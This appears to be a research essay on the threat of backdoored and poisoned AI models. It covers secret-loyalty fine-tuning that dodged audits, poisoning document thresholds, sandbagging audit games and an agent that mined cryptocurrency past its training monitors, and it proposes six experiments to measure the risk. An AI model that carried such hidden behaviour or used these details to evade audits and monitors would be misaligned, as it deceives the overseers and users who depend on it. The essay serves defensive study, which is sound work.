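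A hidden behaviour may also pass from one model to another. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The smaller model had largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. It probably learned them from the text of the answers, so a company that trains its own model on such answers could reproduce the biases without using DeepSeek's weights.

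### Reinforcement learning in use

Most people who use a product of reinforcement learning today are using a language model, since developers rely on reinforcement learning in post-training. These models have little in common with the toy agents.

Companies also use small reinforcement learning agents to control machines and networks. These agents probably spread much less than language models, because a company tends to train one for a single job in one place, and other companies have little reason to download it. To poison such an agent, an attacker would have to get access to that company's simulator, data or software. The damage could still be serious if the agent controlled something important. Vision-language-action models, which control robots, are closer to language models because their developers often start from a pretrained model that others also use.

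### Official and expert assessments

Hidden behaviour is a small part of the House chairmen's case. Four of the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) five findings concern adoption, cost, the copying of American models and Chinese state strategy. The fifth is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence for this finding includes research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when prompts mention politically sensitive subjects, the same kind of result as CrowdStrike's. The chairmen's report also has a classified annex, so the public can't judge all the evidence they relied on.

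Two of the chairmen's twelve recommendations would help against backdoors regardless of a model's country of origin: a standard for recording that origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. If Anysphere had provided such a list, Cursor customers could have learned about the Moonshot model from it. The list would also help a company find every affected product if someone discovered a backdoor in a base model. Neither measure would reveal a backdoor that the original developer had put in.

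In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a different accusation against some of the same developers. They alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models to train their own. Such copying would not imply that the companies had sabotaged their own models.

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews AI risks more broadly, and its 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, lists more than 90 contributors. Work in the same series treats poisoning as a practical possibility, citing the laboratory result with 250 documents. Help Net Security adds that defending against poisoning takes far more work than carrying it out. These judgements rest on experiments, which show what an attacker could do but give little evidence of how often anyone tries. NIST judged in 2025 that poisoning is hard to mount, which is closer to a judgement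 about likelihood, though the later work on comment sections casts some doubt on it.

Policy researchers disagree about how much the country of origin matters. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese models spreads their weaknesses even if the Chinese government does nothing (CNAS, 2026). An article in War on the Rocks attributes the risk primarily to the technology, because tens of billions of parameters are hard to inspect and software developers can hide behind anonymous accounts. Just Security published a proposal for standard trustworthiness tests for all models, including checks for backdoors. A shared standard would make restrictions harder to dismiss as protectionism, but it could be no better than the available detection methods, which remain weak for language models.

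### Models with a secret loyalty

Some researchers are more worried about a model that secretly favours one person, company or state than about one that runs a fixed command. Lamerton and Roger call this favouritism a secret loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They cite Davidson and colleagues, who argue that AI systems secretly loyal to an institution's leaders would make a coup more likely. Governments and AI companies are giving models more important work, so powerful people have more to gain from controlling how the models behave. An insider at a developer could add the loyalty before release.

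Lamerton and Roger built a narrow version of such a model to see whether auditors could find it. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage a user to take extreme, harmful action that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of that kind. The training data also included similar conversations in which the politician was different or the user did not hold such views, and in these the model refused.

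The finished models showed the loyalty in about 70% of suitable test conversations. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views didn't fit and at most 1% where the politician was different. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the near misses showed it in 22% and 19% of these conversations, respectively. Ashcraft and colleagues had used the same remedy in Colorful Memory, so the technique carries over from the grid worlds, at least in the direction of its effect.

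The audits questioned the models in five ways. Across the three main models, none of 1,350 answers revealed the loyalty when the auditors didn't know which politician it favoured, even if they knew which kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the politician, the best result was 17%, from asking one of the models directly. An automated auditor given both the politician and the kind of user flagged the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But it also flagged similar behaviour in 70% of its conversations with an unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a positive result could easily be a false alarm.

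This attack takes far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. A backdoor with a fixed trigger reached nearly 100% success in under 1,000 examples. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison to as little as 3.125% of the data, they kept the number of poisoned examples used in training at about 48,000, counting repeats, and the loyalty appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations. An outsider who plants web pages would struggle to supply this much carefully designed material, so an insider is the more plausible attacker.

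The attack was also detectable in the training data. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could pick out poisoned conversations when it rated samples of the data, though less precisely as the poison became more diluted. A developer can run this check if the people in charge of the data are honest, but someone who downloads only the weights can't.

The models' behavior in this experiment is still far from what a coup would require. The models only encouraged users who were already extreme, and they didn't look for their own ways to help the politician. Lamerton and Roger did not try to build a general loyalty, which would have to work in situations its designer had not foreseen.

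Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty as an increased chance of outputs that favour someone, but only under a certain condition. DeepSeek-R1 similarly became more likely to write insecure code under certain conditions. Unlike in the DeepSeek case, Lamerton and Roger know who put the behaviour into their models and why.

### The case for easier attacks

The threat could be small even if all of these experiments are sound, because attackers have easier options. Help Net Security reports that prompt injection gets past safeguards about half the time if the attacker has ten attempts. An attacker who wants a model's help with hacking can also download one. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says that for roughly $4,400, somebody could cut the refusal rate of a new model by the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

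The banking attacks in South Korea fit this view. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. In that account, the attacker was the one using the model, so the attack didn't depend on the banks using a backdoored model.

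These examples are some evidence that ordinary criminals would not bother with a backdoor. They are weaker evidence about a state or an insider, who might accept a long wait for access to a target that is well protected against other attacks. Easier methods can also become harder as defences improve. The sceptics are probably right about most attackers today, but a single backdoor in a popular base model could do a lot of harm even if such attacks stayed rare.

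### What the lack of known cases shows

If nobody can reliably find backdoors, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose someone starts with a probability $p$ that at least one widely used model contains a malicious backdoor. Let $d$ be the chance that such a backdoor would have become public knowledge by now. After hearing of no cases, the probability should be

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{no known case})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

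With $p$ at 50% and $d$ at 10%, the result is about 47%, so the silence hardly changes the estimate. With $d$ at 90%, the result falls to about 9%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that the conclusion depends mostly on how good detection is.

For language models, $d$ is probably low. TrojAI's detectors did little better than chance when the payload had no fixed wording, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered has no victims to report it. Even after a successful attack, investigators might find stolen passwords and blame ordinary malware. They would also have to show that somebody planted the behaviour on purpose. CrowdStrike found a suspicious pattern in one model, and it is still unclear whether the pattern was deliberate, even though anyone can inspect the model's weights.

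The lack of publicly known cases does count against frequent attacks. If 20 backdoors were in use and each had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, there would be only about a 12% chance that all of them stayed secret. An agent that deletes files or contacts an unknown server leaves traces, and companies investigate when they lose data. Security researchers have exposed other attacks on AI tools, such as the malicious files in Microsoft's code repositories, so a common backdoor with an obvious payload would probably have become public too.

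Heavy use can also set off some triggers by chance. Airbnb's assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day, or about 29 million a year, so a phrase that occurs naturally in one exchange in a million would come up about 29 times a year. Somebody would still have to notice that the answers were wrong. A secret string of characters might never come up, and a small rise in insecure code would be hard to notice without a controlled test like CrowdStrike's. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against common triggers with obvious payloads than against rare triggers or subtle payloads.

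## Experiments that would measure the threat to society

Six kinds of test could supply most of the numbers needed to judge how large the threat is. Researchers have called for some of them and run parts of others. The rest are proposed here to fill gaps in the evidence.

### Expected activations

A rough calculation shows which numbers matter most. The expected number of times a backdoor runs in a year is

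$$E = N \times u \times f \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of systems running the model, $u$ is the number of uses per system per year, $f$ is the share of uses in which the trigger appears, and $s$ is the chance that the payload then runs. The success rates in the next table are the ones Hu and colleagues measured for single attempts by their largest agent, with the rare trigger and the ordinary one. The other inputs are assumptions.

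| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Systems running the model | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Uses per system per year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of uses with the trigger | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Success per triggered use | 1.8% | 50.9% |
| Expected activations per year | 0.0018 | 25,450 |

The low case amounts to one activation in about 560 years, and the high case to about 70 a day. The two cases differ by a factor of 1,000 in trigger frequency, 100 in the number of systems, 28 in the success rate and 5 in the number of uses. Trigger frequency is also the input with the least evidence, because researchers placed the trigger themselves in nearly every experiment.

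An average trigger frequency can hide a risk concentrated in one group of users. If a trigger appeared in 5% of uses at one company with 500 machines, and nowhere else, that company would have about 12,700 activations a year, assuming 1,000 uses per machine and the higher success rate. The calculation should therefore treat each group of users separately and add up the results.

The formula also assumes that nobody discovers the backdoor. If each activation has a 1% chance of exposing it, and everyone then stops using the model at once, the expected total is at most about 100 activations, which would take less than two days in the high case. So for a common trigger, the chance that somebody notices an activation can matter more than the number of systems, unless people keep running copies they have already downloaded.

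### Test 1: one backdoor in several kinds of model

Ashcraft and colleagues suggested assessing the threat in language models, but comparing those models directly with their own agents requires a task that both can do. One suitable task is Colorful Memory, the game in which the agent has to remember an object and choose it at a fork. A small network can receive the grid as numbers, and a language model can read a description of it and reply with a move. The payload would be choosing the wrong object, which harms nobody.

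Researchers would plant this backdoor in a small game-playing network, a small language model and a large one. To separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the network's design, they would also try it in a copy of the small language model with random weights, if that copy can learn the game. In every case the attacker would get one training run and would control only the reward in a fixed number of poisoned episodes.

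The main measurement is the share of all runs, including failures, in which the model responds to the trigger at least 95% of the time and still plays well without it. Clean models would take the same triggered test as a control. In the original experiments, clean Colorful Memory agents chose the wrong object in only 2% to 5% of triggered episodes, so the baseline is low. About 20 runs of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish a 13% rate of successful planting from 54%, the rates in the two lava worlds. A laboratory could afford 20 fine-tuning runs of a large model but hardly 20 pretraining runs, so it would have to poison a stage after pretraining.

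The estimate of the threat should rise if the large language model learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned episodes and kept it through more clean training, and fall if it needed more episodes or soon lost the backdoor. Even if the success rates differed, the same triggers might be easy or hard to plant in every model. Researchers could then use agents that need little compute to decide which attacks to test on agents that need more.

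The main obstacle is defining equal access. Two hundred poisoned episodes are a tiny share of a small agent's training but could be a large share of a language model's fine-tuning. Researchers would have to run the comparison twice, once with the same number of poisoned episodes and once with the same share.

### Test 2: a fixed count or a fixed percentage

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant up to a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Developers now train on far larger corpora, such as the data mixture in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which has 13.73 trillion unique tokens, more than 50 times as many.

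The choice between a fixed count and a fixed percentage leaves out everything in between. A more general rule is

$$n = a D^{b}$$

where $n$ is the number of poisoned documents needed for a given success rate, $D$ is the size of the corpus and $a$ is a constant. If $b$ is 0, the attacker needs a fixed count, and if $b$ is 1, a fixed percentage. Since 100 documents always failed and 250 always succeeded in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number needed could have grown by up to 2.5 times while the corpus grew almost 22 times, which allows $b$ to be as high as 0.3. With that exponent, an attack that took 250 documents at 260 billion tokens would take about 820 at 13.73 trillion. That would still be a very small number, but it applies only to the gibberish payload.

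To measure $b$ separately from the effect of model size, researchers would train models of the same size on corpora of different lengths, such as 100 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens. They would use at least two harmless payloads, such as switching language and running a command that writes a fixed word to a file. Souly and colleagues ask whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

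If the exponent for the command were near 0, an outsider could poison very large models with a manageable amount of text, so the estimate of the threat would rise. It would fall if the exponent were near 1.

Cost is the main obstacle. The researchers could save money by planting several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and a different number of poisoned documents, to measure in a single run how success depends on the amount of poison. They would first have to check on small models that the backdoors don't interfere with each other. They could also resume training from a saved checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, though this would show only what happens to poison in the later part of pretraining.

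### Test 3: survival through production post-training

Souly et al. and Hu et al. both say that the survival of backdoors at realistic scale still needs study. Hu et al. call the effect of model size on survival "the most consequential open question".

In a full test, a developer would copy one of its models partway through pretraining and plant several harmless backdoors in the copy. The copy would then go through the same later training as the developer's product. The staff running that training would not know the triggers or payloads, so they could not adjust the data to remove the backdoors. One payload should lower the reward in reinforcement learning, one should leave it unchanged and one should raise it, because the effect on the reward seems to influence whether a backdoor survives.

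The developer would measure the success rate of single attempts after every stage. It should also record whether its usual monitoring detects anything. Lai and colleagues ran a safety classifier on 409 answers from training in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had learned to contact the attacker's server. The classifier flagged 13, none of which involved the server. They then asked a language model to look for suspicious behaviour, and only one of its 22 flags was correct.

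Network logs may work better. Lai and colleagues describe an Alibaba agent that opened a connection to an outside machine during reinforcement learning and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had planted this behaviour. The training monitors missed it, but the cloud firewall raised an alert.

The estimate of the threat should rise if a neutral payload still ran in several percent of triggered attempts at the end, especially if the poison was a tiny part of the corpus. It should fall if every backdoor disappeared at several developers. One company's result would not be enough, because post-training differs so much between companies.

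Only a few companies can run this test, and they have little reason to publish an embarrassing result. An outside body could ask them to commit to publishing the result before they start. Olmo 3's training recipe is public, so independent researchers could use it to run a similar test on a smaller model.

### Test 4: marker documents on the web

A marker document is a harmless page that contains a unique invented code and no trigger or payload. Researchers could publish such pages on sites whose owners have agreed, wait for web crawlers to collect them, and count how many codes turn up in training corpora. Developers of closed models could search their own data for the codes and report only the total.

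Graf and colleagues only simulated this process for web comments, because posting on live sites could have harmed users or systems. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observed real pages without posting any. They traced the output of several tools that some opponents of AI already use to feed faulty or meaningless text to crawlers. In six months, the public web archive Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of these sources.

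They also searched part of FineWeb, a public training corpus built from that archive. The archive crawls used for that part contained 36 pages from one of the tools, and one of them (2.8%) had reached FineWeb. When the researchers ran the tool's archived pages through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived. The similar rates are some evidence that such simulations are accurate, but one page out of 36 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%.

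How much text survived depended heavily on the filters. Three public pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the text from Poison Fountain, a service that deliberately produces errors. A fourth pipeline kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code, even though about two-thirds of the samples that people checked had defects. None of this text was designed to plant a backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on it.

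A marker test would need ordinary pages for comparison, since most web pages never reach a training corpus. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents for Olmo 3 and were left with 9.7 billion, or about 3.8%, after applying simple rules and removing duplicates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes sorting web pages by subject and filtering each group differently, and reports that commonly used rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the science, code and mathematics pages. Results from public pipelines may therefore be a poor guide to what closed developers keep.

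With 1,000 markers and a true survival rate of 3%, researchers would find about 30 and could place the rate between roughly 2% and 4%. At 3%, an attacker would need about 8,300 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. If only one page in 100,000 survived, the attacker would need 25 million, and the estimate of the threat from outsiders should fall sharply. Researchers should also report the results by language, because Graf and colleagues suspect that an attacker could more easily saturate the web in a language with less text.

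The main obstacle is again getting closed developers to cooperate. Asking a finished chatbot about the codes would miss many of them, since a model may not memorize a code that appeared only once in its training data.

### What 10,000 clean tests can rule out

Companies may object that they already test their models thousands of times before release. The "rule of three" shows how much such testing can establish. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

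$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, like Airbnb's, would fail about 24 times a day.

This limit applies only to the kind of input tested. Hu and colleagues' largest agent had a clean record on standard tasks, but ten thousand more standard tasks would have given no information about its 50.9% success rate with the ordinary trigger.

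Tests drawn at random from real use are more informative, because they include triggers as often as users meet them. But if a trigger occurs once in 10 million uses and works half the time, a tester would need about 60 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the payload. Repeating the same prompts doesn't solve this, because the answers to one prompt aren't independent. If a tester runs 1,000 prompts 32 times each and none of the 32,000 outputs contains the payload, the cautious conclusion is that up to 0.3% of similar prompts could still produce it.

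### Test 5: blind audits

In a blind audit, one team prepares a set of models, some of which have harmless backdoors, and another team has to identify the backdoored ones within a fixed budget. TrojAI ran blind tests of automated detectors. An audit would also let people investigate each model however they chose.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of this kind on a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

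The auditors first spent 160 person-hours on the five models without being allowed to train them, and classified one correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified the three other models as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

These scores can't serve as detection rates for backdoors, because the sandbagging models misbehaved by default and the password made them behave well. A backdoored model does the opposite, so its auditors would see even less in ordinary tests. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, cites an earlier game in which auditors did better, with three of four teams finding a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model.

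Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models, including those in a practice game, and one team of auditors are too few for reliable rates. Estimating a detection rate to within ten percentage points would take up to about 96 backdoored models, plus a similar number of clean ones to measure false alarms. At the 48 hours per model that their auditors spent in the main game, 192 models would take about 9,200 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work. Human auditors also can't repeat a game once they know the answers, but AI auditors with no memory of earlier rounds could, so they might examine all the models while people checked a sample.

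The audit should include different levels of access, from the weights alone to the training data and a clean original. It should also include backdoors that work only some of the time. If auditors with a realistic budget missed many backdoors or accused many clean models, the estimate of the threat should rise. If they found nearly all the backdoors with few false alarms, the estimate should fall, and the lack of known cases would be better evidence of safety.

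The hardest part is making the planted backdoors resemble a real attacker's. Several independent teams could prepare the models and earn a reward for each backdoor that the auditors miss.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up their own red team, a group that tries to break a system before others do, or use a certification body. They list models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the areas TrojAI did not cover. They also write that IARPA, the intelligence research agency that ran TrojAI, and DARPA, its military counterpart, plan to continue the work in other programmes, which they do not name.

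### Test 6: replicas of real workplaces

Researchers still need to measure how often triggers occur after deployment and how much damage a payload does under normal permissions. A test would begin with a clean model. Companies would count how often certain kinds of text, file names and tool combinations appear in their agents' logs, and share only the totals. To show with 95% confidence that something occurs in fewer than one use in a million, researchers would need to observe about three million uses without seeing it.

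They would then build isolated copies of several workplaces, such as a software company, a hospital office and a bank's support desk. Each copy would have realistic projects, messages and permissions, but invented personal data and fake passwords. A backdoored agent would do ordinary tasks there, with triggers appearing as often as they did in the logs. The researchers would have to insert rare triggers more often than that and correct for the difference in the calculation.

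The payload might write a fixed word to a file or try to contact a dummy server inside the replica. Running it in a working system matters because most studies measure only what the model writes. Hu and colleagues used another language model to check whether their agents' commands were executable, and it classified 98.5% as executable with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% with the rare one. This check does not show how often a sandbox, a firewall or a person would have stopped those commands.

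For each activation, researchers would record whether those controls stopped it, how many fake passwords the agent could have reached, how long it took anyone to notice, and how many hours of work the repair would have taken. They would report the worst cases as well as the average, because one activation on a critical server could do more harm than thousands on disposable machines. Frequent triggers, late discovery and wide access would raise the estimate of the threat. If ordinary controls stopped nearly every payload, the estimate should fall, even if backdoors were easy to plant.

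The main obstacle is making the experiments realistic. Staff who know an attack is coming will be more careful than usual, so they could agree in advance to take part in a security study without knowing which sessions included the backdoor. The researchers would explain everything afterwards. A replica can also lack the rare files and habits that would trigger a real backdoor.

### Safety, consent and publication

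In all six tests, the payload should be harmless even if it runs outside the intended setting. An agent can write a meaningless word to a file instead of deleting anything, and contact a local dummy server instead of a real address. Researchers should run poisoned models on machines that can't reach the internet, keep a register of every copy, store the models securely and delete them when the study ends.

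Taylor and colleagues published their models, which is easier to justify when the hidden behaviour is scoring poorly on a test. The model behind a command-line agent should stay private if it has a working backdoor, because somebody could replace the harmless payload with a harmful one.

Researchers need site owners' consent to post marker documents, so they can't leave them as comments on strangers' websites. Each page should carry a notice that explains its purpose to human readers. An owner's permission doesn't cover the developers who later collect the page, so researchers should use only as many markers as the statistical analysis requires, and afterwards give developers the list of codes so that the developers can remove them. Observing pages that already exist avoids most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues had approval from their ethics board, limited the rate of their requests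 and did not put any of the tools' output online.

Publishing the results could also help attackers. Souly and colleagues published their findings but withheld their code and data. They argue that publicity favours defenders, because an attacker has to choose the poison first and a defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This is a good argument for publishing the number of documents an attack needs, but a weaker one for publishing details of what gets past a filter. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, either 16.4% or 91.9% of meaningless pages survived, depending on a single formatting feature. Developers need to know such details, but the public can judge the threat from the overall survival rate.

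A reasonable rule is to publish the design, number of runs, success rates and all failures, but share triggers, poisoned text and filter weaknesses only with developers who can act on them. Researchers should also state before each test which results would raise or lower their estimate of the threat. Otherwise a company could present a surviving backdoor as a minor laboratory finding, or a security firm could present one success in a hundred attempts as proof of a crisis.
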